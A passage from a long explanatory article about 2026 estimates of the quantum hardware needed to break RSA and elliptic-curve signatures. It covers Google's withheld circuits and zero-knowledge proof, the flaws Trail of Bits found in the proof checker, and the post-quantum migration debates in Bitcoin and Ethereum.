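| Bit flips about once a century, with a simpler code | 49,649 | 2.67 days |
| Bit flips about once a century, built for speed | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

Thompson's complaint clearly applies here, because the smallest figure depends on qubits that nobody has made. But a much weaker assumption raises the estimate surprisingly little. Allowing a bit flip every hour instead of every century doubles the size of the machine, to less than half of Oratomic's 102,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips adds about 14 per cent to the size.

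The simpler code in the table matters too, because the denser one requires a chip with two facing layers. Harry Zhou, a physicist at MIT, told Physics World in the spring that superconducting machines might eventually use dense codes, but on a timescale beyond ten years. If he is right, about 50,000 qubits is the better figure for this hardware, which would still need the century without bit flips.

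The team estimates that breaking secp256k1, the curve Google studied, would take about 30,000 cat qubits and one hour. It calls this a rough upper bound because it reused parts it had designed for RSA. Google's machine would be faster but would need up to 17 times as many qubits, though qubits of that kind already exist in small numbers.

Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 had already dropped from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and about 100,000 in February 2026. The February paper originally had "breaking RSA-2048" in its title. Aaronson writes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that he persuaded the researchers to change the title because journalists would think they had actually broken RSA-2048.

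It is uncertain how much further the estimates can fall. Aaronson suggested in April that a machine needs at least enough qubits to write down the key, which would make the minimum for elliptic curves about 100 times lower than the current estimates. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, replied that this rule had already failed for RSA, where the best methods use about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits.

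### Broken qubits on a chip

In September, Marin Ivezic raised a different objection, arguing in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that the well-known figures don't account for defective qubits. He focused on Gidney's 2025 estimate of just under a million qubits to break RSA-2048, which assumes that every qubit in the grid works. The same question applies to Google's March estimate, which uses the same error-correcting code on the same kind of chip.

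A manufacturing fault in one qubit disrupts the error checks around it, because the surface code checks for errors by comparing neighbouring qubits in a fixed grid. If one qubit in 1,000 were defective, a chip with half a million qubits would have 500 such faults. Adding 500 spare qubits at the edge would not help, because they could not take the defective qubits' places in the grid.

*LUCI in the Surface Code with Dropouts* describes a way to redesign the checks to go around broken qubits and connections. When a single connection or checking qubit is broken, the code keeps its full protection against errors that spread across the chip but loses half its protection against errors that build up over successive rounds of checking. A machine could make up for that by running more rounds, which would take longer.

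Researchers have also tried working around defects on real hardware. On an IBM processor whose qubits each connect to only two or three others, *Avoiding Defects within Heavy-Hexagon Architecture* (2026) found that circuits designed to avoid the defects reduced logical errors by about 10 per cent per round. The improvement is encouraging but small, and the processor was tiny compared with the machine Google has in mind. Ivezic's objection probably means that a real chip would have to be somewhat larger or slower than estimated but could still work.

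The objection doesn't apply to Oratomic. Andersen and Greplova point out that atoms of the same kind are identical, so none of them has manufacturing defects. Atomic machines lose atoms instead, and have to keep replacing them.

### Google's October result and other experiments

On 15 October Google announced apparent progress on errors. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) wrote in *Bringing the magic* that its researchers had tested "magic state cultivation" and that *Science* had published the results. The surface code can't directly perform every operation that Shor's algorithm needs, including the Toffoli gate, so the machine has to prepare "magic states" separately and use them up as it calculates. Preparing good ones has long been among the most resource-intensive parts of plans to run the algorithm. Cultivation grows them from a small patch of qubits, checks them along the way and throws out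 the failures.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* that the experiment used 54 of the 105 qubits on Google's Willow chip and reduced errors about 40-fold, to roughly one in 10,000. The team kept only about 8 per cent of its attempts. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google Achieves 99.99% Fidelity in Magic State Cultivation Experiment* puts the target error rate for factoring RSA-2048 at about one in 10 billion, a million times lower. Designers plan to close the gap with further steps that turn several imperfect magic states into fewer, better ones.

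The result supports both kinds of machine, because Oratomic's design also starts from cultivated magic states. It answers a small part of Thompson's complaint by testing one assumption that he could have called untested. The team's preprint, *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, is dated 17 December 2025, so the experiment came before both papers and isn't evidence that progress has sped up since March.

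Gidney had given his reasons for optimism a week after that preprint in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (2025), where he predicted that the best achievable qubit quality would improve drastically within a few years. He began with a 2014 experiment in which nine qubits protected a single ordinary bit for about 100 microseconds. This was useless as storage, but the bit outlasted the individual qubits. Aaronson agrees that progress may eventually look like a sudden jump from outside, but says he doesn't know how long it will take.

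Other results from the autumn are modest steps in the same direction. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) used an IBM processor that outsiders can use through the cloud, and *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) linked logical qubits instead of only storing them. In December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would take ordinary supercomputers years. Google's smaller circuit needs about 17 times as many logical qubits, and they would have to stay reliable through 90 million Toffoli gates.

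The clearest advance with atoms since March came in November, when physicists trapped an array of 11,000. But critics were more concerned about whether a machine could run each round of checks in a millisecond and perform accurate operations across thousands of atoms, and trapping more atoms doesn't show whether either is possible.

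## The dispute over Google's decision to withhold its algorithm

Google's figures were hard to check in the spring of 2026 because, unusually, the company had not published the circuits behind them. After talking to the US government, it released only their sizes and a zero-knowledge proof that it had them. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same. Many security researchers thought withholding the circuits was a mistake, and by June one of the paper's authors agreed.

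Oratomic also withheld information and briefed officials. Westerbaan wrote in Cloudflare's April post that Oratomic explained its basic approach but deliberately left out crucial details. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* adds that the vague parts include error-correction steps that the team's most optimistic projections depend on, so outside researchers could not fully evaluate them. Oratomic left its readers worse off than Google did in that respect, because it offered no proof to make up for the gaps. Most of the argument has still been about Google, probably because nobody had announced this kind of result in this way before.

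### What the proof establishes

Google proved a narrower claim than the headlines reported. According to Babbush and colleagues, the proof shows that the team has a circuit of a stated size that performs one step of the calculation, adding two points on the curve secp256k1, and gets the right answer on most inputs. Shor's algorithm repeats that step, which accounts for most of the computation.

Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and Toffoli gates. The program generates the inputs from the circuit itself, which is meant to stop Google from choosing inputs that its circuit happens to get right. An ordinary computer can run the program because circuits of this kind are easy to simulate. A separate tool then produced a short proof that the program had run successfully on some circuit and reported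 the qubit and gate counts. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

The tests put a fairly tight limit on how often the circuit can fail. If it gave a wrong answer for one in 1,000 inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be 0.999 to the power 9,024, or about 1 in 8,000. A circuit that failed on one in 10,000 inputs would pass about 40 per cent of the time, so the proof can't rule out rare failures, but they hardly matter here. The full calculation needs only 28 of these additions, according to Schrottenloher (2026) in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, so even one failure in 1,000 would spoil fewer than three runs in 100.

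Google's headline gate counts follow from the proof by simple arithmetic. The proof shows that the faster of the two circuits uses at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates per addition. Twenty-eight additions take about 59 million gates, and looking up stored values adds 5 to 6 million, which keeps the total under the 70 million that Google announced. This total assumes the usual way of assembling the calculation from these steps, which recent work on the problem generally uses.

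The proof does not cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and a running time of minutes. Those figures depend on assumptions about the chip and its error correction, so someone could verify the proof and still doubt that anybody can build the machine. A reader also has to trust that Google's program checks what Google says it checks, and that the tool used to produce the proof is sound.

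Danylo Yakymenko objected in the comments under Aaronson's 1 April post that Google had published only the digital fingerprint of a circuit, which could be the fingerprint of anything. Craig Gidney, one of the Google authors, replied that the proof ties the fingerprint to the circuit that passed the tests, and Yakymenko accepted this. Another reader recalled that Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram and decoded it two years later. An anagram lets its author claim priority afterwards, but nobody can tell whether the hidden claim is true until it is decoded, whereas Google's proof was supposed to establish immediately that its claim was true.

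### Google's reasons

Babbush and colleagues accept that full publication has been the standard in their field, and their team followed it when it reduced the estimates for RSA. They now think a detailed design might help an attacker. But if nobody published new estimates, defenders would overestimate how large a machine an attack needs and might put off upgrading. The team therefore published the sizes but withheld the circuits, intending to warn defenders without helping attackers.

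Google presents its decision to withhold the algorithm as a form of responsible disclosure, the custom of keeping a security flaw's details private for a while so that others can fix it. For ordinary software the delay is usually a few months. It is often longer when a flaw is hard to fix, such as one in hardware or a technical standard, and replacing elliptic curves is hard. Google also supplied a proof of its estimate partly because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, and a frightening estimate without support could do damage even if it were wrong.

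Google's decision only partly resembles responsible disclosure. Software makers often need the details of a flaw to repair it, but nobody needs Google's circuit to install ML-DSA, so withholding it does little to slow defenders. But a normal embargo ends, and the authors argue for withholding the circuit without setting a date for publication. Goodin (2026), in *Quantum computers need vastly fewer resources than thought to break vital encryption*, calls the decision a complete turnaround for Google, whose Project Zero team is known for its strict policy of disclosing flaws after 90 days.

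The decision was also less settled inside Google than the paper suggests. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he found the improvement about a year before his post of 1 June and intended to publish it, as he had with similar ones. This time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The worry was that a code-breaking machine might arrive within years, before some companies, especially hardware makers, had replaced their old cryptography. Gidney puts the chance of that between 10 and 50 per cent. The proof was a compromise, and he admits that he didn't take much persuading, since he had always wanted to publish one.

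### The case for publishing

At the end of 2025, before Google withheld its algorithm, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that people who estimate the size of code-breaking quantum computers would at some point stop publishing, and that for all anyone knew they already had. He recalled how physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In February 1939, Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained in *Nature* how a uranium nucleus could split. By March 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, they sent the result only through military channels.

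Aaronson thought of Frisch and Peierls again when he got early word of Google's result. But this time the cryptographers and security researchers he most respects, whom he doesn't name, told him that their field had decades of experience with the question and that "the answer is that you publish". They added that if publication terrified people who were still using vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed that. Aaronson himself came to doubt that secrecy would achieve much, because other groups might soon find the smaller circuit once they knew it existed.

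Babbush and colleagues write that Aaronson has "recently oscillated" between wanting total secrecy and wanting full transparency. Judging by these two posts, that is a little unfair. In the earlier post he predicted that researchers would fall silent but did not recommend it, and in the later one he mostly reported advice from other people.

The comparison with 1940 doesn't fit Google's decision very well. Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret because it showed that a bomb might be small enough to build, whereas Google published its estimate and withheld the method. A warning about elliptic curves also gives people a reason to install a replacement that already exists, while cities had no comparable defense against an atomic bomb.

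Westerbaan took Google's silence about its method as a bad sign. In Cloudflare's April post, he quoted Aaronson's warning about the day when researchers stop publishing their estimates, and added, "That point has now passed indeed." Taken literally, this was wrong, because both Google and Oratomic had just published estimates. He worried more broadly that progress on code-breaking machines would increasingly happen out of public view. That is hard to test because outsiders cannot count unannounced results, although researchers have published a good deal since then.

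Valsorda's objection was more practical. He expected other people to rederive and improve the circuit well before anyone had the hardware to run it, so he thought keeping it secret would protect nobody. He attributed what he saw as Google's mistake to physicists not being experts in disclosure.

Matthew Green was harsher, telling Goodin that it was "alarmist" to claim an immediate security risk from an algorithm for a computer that doesn't exist. He called the secrecy "more of a PR trick than a serious concern anyone has". Green is right that the circuit was no use to an attacker in 2026, but the charge of publicity-seeking is harder to support. Gidney describes a real disagreement about safety, and he later wrote that withholding the algorithm had failed, which someone defending a publicity exercise would be unlikely to admit. A company can have several motives at once, though. Some of Aaronson's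 readers wondered whether Google was protecting its intellectual property, and Quanta Magazine notes that the details researchers have begun to conceal might interest competitors as well as criminals.

One of the better arguments against secrecy came from an anonymous reader of Aaronson's 2025 post, who asked how an organisation able to build a large quantum computer could be clueless about programming it. Google's circuits would greatly reduce the size of the machine such an organisation needed. But withholding them would protect people only from a group that could build hundreds of thousands of working qubits yet could not find or hire anyone able to work out a better circuit, which would be odd, at least for a government or a large company.

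Specialists also suspected that the withheld algorithm contained little that was new. In early April, Marcel Tiepelt wrote in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on a forum run by NIST, that Google's figures were "not so surprising" and that its team had probably used optimisations similar to those in an earlier work. The consultant Marin Ivezic defended Google in the same thread, arguing that the proof was the responsible way to disclose the claims and let people verify them without the circuits.

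### A false proof that passed

On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits showed that verifying the claims was harder than it had seemed. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof for a circuit that apparently improved on Google's by every measure. The firm had made no quantum breakthrough. Its proof was false, but programming errors in Google's checking software had allowed it to pass, and nobody could have told it from a genuine one by looking at the proof alone.

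Google repaired the software. Its scientific claim was unaffected, because the firm that found the flaw had shown that someone could cheat, not that Google had. For about two weeks, though, the proof had been weaker evidence than it appeared. A proof that passed verification could mean either that Google had the circuits or that somebody had exploited a mistake in the program, and readers had to rely on Google's reputation to decide which. Few people would seriously have suspected Google of forgery, but the proof was meant to convince readers who didn't want to take the company's word, including a cryptocurrency community that Babbush and colleagues describe as historically sceptical.

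Someone who wanted to drive down the price of a cryptocurrency could also have used the errors to publish a fake breakthrough with a proof that seemed to confirm it. Trail of Bits says that Google's fixes prevent this and strengthen its original claims.

The firm thought it impossible to judge, without seeing the circuits, whether Google had been right to withhold them, but it said that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute for eventually publishing the details. In ordinary computer security, it explained, good practice is to wait 30 days after a fix is available and then publish everything. The delay gives people time to install the fix and keeps unskilled attackers from exploiting the flaw, while the later publication helps defenders who rely on the technical details.

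Not all of this applies to quantum computing. Unskilled attackers aren't a concern when nobody has a suitable machine, and 30 days is far too short to replace the world's signatures. The argument for eventual publication applies better, because other researchers need the details for their own work. Oratomic, for example, had to estimate how Google's circuits divide their work before calculating how long its atoms would take to run them.

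Trail of Bits also argued that open papers are easier to build on, citing its own attack as an example. Google had released a well-documented simulator and thorough instructions for producing the proof. The firm says it found the errors only because of these materials, and that Google could then fix them. A company that had also kept its checking program secret would have looked more secure, but the errors would probably still be there. The firm added that researchers who publish only a proof imply they are confident nobody else will find the same improvement independently.

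Trail of Bits' broadest conclusion was that zero-knowledge proofs, which people sometimes describe as removing the need for trust, instead change whom and what a reader has to trust. A reader who would once have trusted experts in quantum computing now has to trust a programming language, a compiler, a proof system and the cryptographers who understand them. In Google's case this was arguably worse, because a dozen specialists could have found a mistake in a published circuit, but few of them would have thought to look for one in the software that checked a hidden circuit.

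### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June, 63 days after Google submitted its paper, Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, published circuits about the same size as Google's. He released his code with the paper, following the practice of earlier researchers, who wanted others to be able to reproduce their results in full. He left the arguments for secrecy to others because he considered them beyond the scope of his paper. Gidney congratulated him the same day on being the first to match Google's circuits.

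*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents worked on the same step of the calculation. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, was one of the organisers. By 26 July the participants had published figures below Google's, although the two groups count slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate. In September the quantum computer maker IonQ published its own estimate for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures. In October *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) examined a further result from the competition, and in November *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) examined how much smaller the calculation can get.

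So withholding the circuits gained two months. During that time, nobody had a machine that could run them, and no large organisation could have replaced its signatures, so it is hard to see whom the delay protected. Valsorda's prediction has proved correct. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until somebody built a quantum computer with hundreds of thousands of qubits, or at least tens of thousands of atoms.

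Gidney had not expected the algorithm to stay secret for the year. He writes that his team had already published the key ideas, and anyone who read those papers carefully could work out the rest. The announcement may have made the secret even harder to keep. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks a large company's claim to have a secret solution could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. He says Google's paper led directly to the open competition. People also search differently when they know a solution exists, because they don't have to worry about wasting their time. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

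Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says that Google's secrecy "backfired". The competition partly supports this, since its participants got below Google's figures within four months. But Google's attention to the problem can't explain all the later progress. Trail of Bits mentions a related open paper by Han Luo and colleagues that came out only days after Google's announcement, so other people must already have been working on elliptic curves. Some of the later results would surely have appeared even if Google had published its circuits in March, and perhaps sooner.

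Without the proof, the people who objected to publication might have insisted that Google say nothing. In that case, the rest of the world would not have learned in March that the machine could be so much smaller, and Oratomic would not have had Google's circuit sizes for its own estimate. The compromise was more useful than silence, but it is difficult to find an advantage over ordinary publication. Gidney himself calls the benefits negligible and concludes, "We should just publish openly."

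Ivezic defended Google's approach on the NIST forum but came to share this view two months later. In June, in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) wrote that it was a contradiction to hide a circuit while announcing what it could achieve. He values Schrottenloher's paper mainly because security teams can now check the figures, so most of the uncertainty about when quantum computers could break codes now comes from the hardware.

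Gidney's last objection is that zero-knowledge proofs would endanger researchers once code-breaking machines exist. A proof would reveal to every criminal and intelligence agency exactly who knew how to make attacks more efficient, and some of them might use threats or violence to get the details. He thinks it would be idiotic to publish one then. If he is right, researchers should not use these proofs when secrecy matters most, and anyone who finds a more efficient attack at that point will have to choose between publishing it in full and telling the public nothing.

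## Responses from Bitcoin and Ethereum researchers

Google addressed its paper to people who own and run cryptocurrencies, although the same calculation threatens much of the web. Babbush and colleagues say they did so because cryptocurrencies depend heavily on elliptic-curve cryptography, which takes a smaller quantum computer to break than RSA does, and because there is almost no way to undo a theft. A bank can cancel a forged transfer or compensate the customer, but on most blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns which coins, a transfer made with a forged signature is permanent.

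Valsorda thought web security mattered more, and he is surely right about the number of people at risk. A machine that could break secp256k1 could break P-256 about as easily, and a forged certificate could harm people who have never owned cryptocurrency. But the web has more ways to recover, and a thief with the first such machine might still prefer to steal coins, because a stolen key gives direct access to money. Babbush and colleagues suspect that the first sign of a working machine could be a theft on a blockchain rather than an announcement.

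The Google paper states that none of its authors had bet against any cryptocurrency when it came out. Some own cryptocurrencies, including ones that use post-quantum cryptography, and could gain if worried investors moved their money into those.

### Coins whose keys are already visible

Whoever knows the private key to some bitcoin can spend it. Most addresses contain only a hash of the matching public key, and Shor's algorithm can't recover a key from its hash. The public key appears on the blockchain when the owner first spends from the address. If coins remain at the address or arrive later, an attacker can take as long as necessary to work out the private key from the public one. Babbush and colleagues call this an at-rest attack, and even a slow quantum computer could carry one out.

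They estimate that about 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of the total, have visible public keys. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026) lists a price of $44,392 per bitcoin on 5 December, which made those coins worth about $306 billion.

About 1.7 million of the exposed coins are in Bitcoin's earliest type of wallet, which records the public key openly. Most of these have not moved since 2009, and about a million probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. Taproot, an address type that Bitcoin added in 2021, also shows the key, and more than a fifth of transactions used it in 2025. Most of the other exposed coins are at addresses that people have used more than once, often for convenience. Several large exchanges also reuse addresses.

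Many owners could reduce the danger without waiting for any change to Bitcoin. At most 2.3 million of the exposed coins are at addresses that have spent nothing for five years. The owners of the other 4.6 million or so are apparently active and could move their coins to new addresses that hide the public key.

The other two thirds of all bitcoin are not exposed in this way, as long as the owners haven't revealed their keys elsewhere, such as by using them on another blockchain. Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle and add new transactions, is also safe for the foreseeable future. Mining relies on hashes, and Babbush and colleagues calculate that even an impossibly fast quantum miner would do less than a hundredth of the work of one popular mining machine.

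They consider Ethereum more exposed than Bitcoin because people keep the same Ethereum account for years, the first payment from an account reveals its public key, and older accounts have no way to replace that key. Some accounts also control far more money than they hold. For example, a few administrators' keys control the programs behind Tether and USD Coin, two digital currencies that track the dollar, so someone who forged enough of the administrators' signatures could issue unbacked coins.

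### Nine minutes against ten

The other kind of risk that Babbush and colleagues describe is an on-spend attack, which targets payments that the network has not yet confirmed. Every Bitcoin payment reveals a public key while it waits to enter the next block of transactions. After doing half of the calculation in advance, Google's hypothetical machine would need about nine minutes to find the private key, slightly less than the ten minutes Bitcoin takes on average to add a block. It could then try to redirect the coins.

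Bitcoin blocks arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, so the owner may win or lose the race against a nine-minute attack. If blocks arrive every T minutes on average, the chance that none arrives within nine minutes is e^(−9/T). For Bitcoin that is e^(−0.9), or about 41 per cent. Currencies with shorter average waits are much safer from this attack.

| Currency | Average time between blocks | Chance that a nine-minute attack succeeds |
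|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 10 minutes | about 41% |
| Litecoin | 2.5 minutes | under 3% |
| Zcash | 75 seconds | under 1 in 1,300 |
| Dogecoin | 1 minute | under 1 in 8,000 |

These figures assume the attacker sees the payment immediately and miners accept the forged one. They also assume no other payments are queued, which helps the owner. Google's more compact circuit would take about 12 minutes, which reduces the attack's chance of success against Bitcoin to 30 per cent. Ethereum's blocks arrive every 12 seconds or so, too quickly for this attack. If the first machine is too slow for on-spend attacks, as an atomic one probably would be, hiding public keys would protect Bitcoin holders fairly well. If it is fast enough, spending would be safe only with new signature schemes.

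### Two co-authors and Coinbase's panel

Justin Drake, a co-author of the Google paper, said on the day Google announced it that he saw "at least a 10% chance" that a quantum computer will recover a secp256k1 private key by 2032, according to PC Gamer. He later raised the figure to 50 per cent, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*. Both figures are his own estimates, not Google's. Because the first was a minimum, his estimate may have risen by less than 40 percentage points. The 50 per cent figure is higher than the top of the range in the Global Risk Institute's survey, even though the survey's forecast period ended about three years later.

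Drake and his co-author Dan Boneh belong to a six-member panel that Coinbase set up in January. The other members are Scott Aaronson, Sreeram Kannan, Dahlia Malkhi and Yehuda Lindell, Coinbase's head of cryptography. Lindell told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to make the industry "prepared, not just reactive". The panel published its first position paper on 21 April, according to *Coinbase Quantum Paper* (2026).

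The panel was calmer than Drake. UC Santa Barbara's *No quantum threat yet, but crypto must prepare now* summarises its warning that preparation will take years and must begin now, although no dangerous machine exists. According to The Quantum Insider's *Coinbase Advisers Warn Quantum Computing Will Crack Blockchain Encryption* (2026), the panel thought quantum computers still had to improve by at least two orders of magnitude. The panel also repeated the figure of 6.9 million exposed bitcoin, but this is weak confirmation because two of its members had worked on Google's paper.

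The panel and Google's researchers disagree about warning signs. The panel listed milestones to watch for, including an error-corrected run of Shor's algorithm on a number as small as 21. Babbush and his colleagues at Google warn that a public demonstration on a small elliptic curve might come too late to be useful. Boneh and Drake co-wrote both papers. The two positions are compatible if people treat the milestones as late warnings and start preparing before they are reached.

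For individual payments, the panel recommends "1-of-2 signing". Each wallet would register an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key, and either could authorise a payment. Owners would keep using the small elliptic-curve signatures until the danger was close, and the network would then stop accepting them. Bernstein instead favours hybrid signatures, which require both keys.

1-of-2 signing is attractive because it lets a blockchain keep using the smaller old signatures for now. The panel estimates that simply switching to the much larger post-quantum signatures could cut the number of payments a blockchain can handle by 90 per cent or more. But 1-of-2 signing gives no protection until the network turns the old signatures off, so someone who built a quantum computer in secret could steal coins before anybody knew to turn them off.

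The panel suggests adding post-quantum checkpoints to networks such as Ethereum. Ethereum relies on about a million validators, participants whose signatures confirm new blocks, and no post-quantum scheme yet combines their signatures as efficiently as the current one. Because each block contains a hash of the previous one, an occasional post-quantum signature would protect all earlier blocks from forgery. The network would still have to settle disputes about anything forged since the last checkpoint.

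### The case against hurrying

Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued against rushing to change signatures in a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*. He is a research partner at a16z, an investment firm that holds digital assets. The essay gives prices as of December 2025, so it predates both papers, and it has no notice of a later revision.

Thaler wanted people to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but he saw no such urgency for signatures. He thought that programming errors, and attacks that extract keys from faulty implementations, would be a bigger danger than quantum computers for years. Researchers using ordinary computers had already broken two candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, well into NIST's selection process. A blockchain that chose too early might get a worse scheme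 and have to migrate again. He made an exception for software updates, which he wanted to protect with hash-based signatures immediately so that people could still receive fixes safely if a quantum computer arrived unexpectedly.

His timeline has held up less well than his list of drawbacks. He called a code-breaking machine "highly unlikely" in the 2020s and "ambitious" even within ten years, partly because he thought it would need thousands of logical qubits and at least hundreds of thousands of physical ones. Google's design needs fewer logical qubits than he expected, though its number of physical qubits is within his range. Oratomic's designs need far fewer physical qubits. He counted only machines that could break a key within about a month, which excludes Oratomic's two smaller designs but includes its ten-day one. The papers weaken his forecast but don't refute it, because nobody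 has built any of these machines.

Thaler also advised blockchains to follow the web's unhurried approach to adopting post-quantum signatures. Within months, Google and Cloudflare had made authentication a priority. But Bernstein's attacks on faulty ML-DSA implementations and Claude's lattice results later supported Thaler's caution about the new signature schemes.

In practice, his position was close to the Coinbase panel's. He wanted Bitcoin to start planning at once because its community changes the rules slowly and because moving all the vulnerable coins would take months at the current transaction rate. Both reasons apply even if the danger is remote. Neither he nor the panel wanted every payment to use a large new signature immediately.

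### What to do with abandoned coins

Bitcoin can't upgrade a coin without its owner, so once new signatures exist, people will have to move their coins to new addresses. Those who have died or lost their keys can't do this. The network could leave their coins for whoever has a quantum computer, make them unspendable after a certain date, or limit how quickly anyone can spend them. Babbush and colleagues report that an informal poll at a 2025 conference in San Francisco found roughly equal support for each option.

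In *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*, Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026) argue for restricting old coins. Their draft is BIP-361, one of the Bitcoin Improvement Proposals through which developers suggest changes. They argue that thefts on this scale would destroy confidence in Bitcoin, and that the attacker might be a hostile state with no interest in preserving the coins' value. They add that a fixed deadline would push exchanges and wallet makers to upgrade. They quote Nakamoto's remark that lost coins make everyone else's "worth slightly more", and infer that coins recovered by quantum computer would make everyone else's worth less.

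Opponents see freezing coins as confiscation. Thaler points out that nobody can tell an abandoned wallet from one whose owner is waiting. Some owners may never hear of the deadline. Bitcoin's supporters value it partly because no authority can take their coins, so a freeze could itself lower the price by setting a precedent. If a quantum computer able to steal the coins didn't arrive for another 30 years, the network would have taken people's property decades before the threat existed.

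A compromise in BIP-361 has narrowed the dispute by including a way for many people who miss the deadline to recover their coins. An earlier draft, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, was harsher towards them. Most wallets made since 2012 generate their keys from a secret seed. A quantum attacker could work out a private key from its public key, but in suitable wallets could not work backwards to the secret the wallet derived it from. An owner could therefore still spend the coins by proving knowledge of that secret. Lopp and colleagues don't yet know how much of the supply this would cover.

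It would not help with the earliest coins, including those attributed to Nakamoto, because their owners have no known secret of this kind. For those coins, BIP-361 supports a spending limit called Hourglass, and the Coinbase panel also favours a limit. If the 1.7 million earliest coins are in lots of 50, the usual mining reward at the time, they could all be spent in about eight months under a limit of one transaction per block. *Coinbase Quantum Paper* describes a limit of one bitcoin per block, under which spending them all would take about 32 years.

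The harm from doing nothing also depends on the quantum computer's speed. If each key protected 50 coins, Nakamoto's million would be spread over about 20,000 keys. One of Google's machines, at nine minutes per key, could work through them in about four months. Oratomic's fastest design, at ten days per key, would need more than 500 years. The Quantum Insider reports that a different million bitcoin are held at just 11 addresses. The panel sees a sudden emptying of those addresses as a possible early warning. A slow machine would probably threaten these coins first, but their owners may still be able to move them.

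Babbush and colleagues propose that governments legalise "digital salvage", treating abandoned coins like sunken treasure, while encouraging the Bitcoin community to destroy them. They argue that if taking the coins is illegal, only criminals and hostile states will do it. They also want a separate blockchain where people who recovered old coins could return them to owners who can prove ownership another way. They acknowledge that legal salvage would give companies a powerful incentive to build quantum computers. Most of the authors work for a company that is building one, which is a good reason to treat their advice with caution.

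For coins that owners can rescue, the case for restricting old signatures looks stronger, since they would have years of notice and a second chance. A strict spending limit seems better than a freeze for the earliest coins, because it would slow a thief without taking anything from an owner who reappeared. But it would still allow theft, and neither side has a way to protect both the missing owners and the price.

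### The proposals at the end of 2026

In April, Ethereum had the most detailed public plan of any major blockchain, according to The Quantum Insider. Its developers plan to use hash-based signatures for payments and validators, with compact proofs that bundle many signatures. Thaler describes an emergency plan to freeze vulnerable accounts and let owners recover them by proving that they know their seed. Babbush and colleagues expect Ethereum to migrate faster than Bitcoin, even though it has more to fix. Other networks built on Ethereum set their own timetables. Optimism, for example, has given its users until January 2036, more than three years after the date in Drake's estimate.

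Bitcoin had no complete plan. The draft BIP-360 would offer a version of Taproot that hides the public key, which would help against slow quantum computers but wouldn't add a post-quantum signature. BIP-361 was still a draft in June and can't take effect until Bitcoin has such a signature. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Post-Quantum Proposal Could Arrive in 2027, Blockstream Researcher Says* (2026) reported that Jonas Nick expected a concrete proposal in 2027, using a hash-based scheme called SHRINCS+. This would avoid the doubts about lattices, but hash-based signatures tend to be even larger.

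Two days later, Nick and eight other developers made post-quantum signatures their "top priority". In their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026), they promise drafts by the end of January 2027, covering a signature scheme, its integration into Bitcoin and at least one new type of address. They cite the discoveries that the US government had referred to the day before, but say they know of no concrete attack and have no private information. They signed as individuals, and Bitcoin's users will decide whether to adopt the changes. EconoTimes reported on 5 December, the day of Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement, that bitcoin had fallen more than 11 per cent in 24 hours and that the new signatures had no activation date.

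Even if Bitcoin's users agreed quickly, the transition would take years. BIP-361 would stop people from sending coins to vulnerable addresses about three years after activation and restrict the old signatures two years later. If users activated it at the start of 2028, which would be fast by their standards, the old signatures would remain fully usable until about 2033.

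## Deadlines at Google, IBM and government agencies

Several companies and governments brought forward the deadlines for their own systems in 2026, though nobody can set a deadline for Bitcoin's users to replace their signatures. The Google and Oratomic papers probably prompted fewer of these changes than the timing suggests. Google announced its deadline before either paper came out, and the rush of changes in December followed a different discovery.

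### Google moved before the papers

On 25 March, five days before the papers began to appear, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg announced that Google would complete its move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. That is a year earlier than the company's previous target, according to CSO Online. Some accounts get the order of events wrong, including PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Fast-Tracks Plans to Defeat Q-Day Threat*, which says Google changed its date after the two papers.

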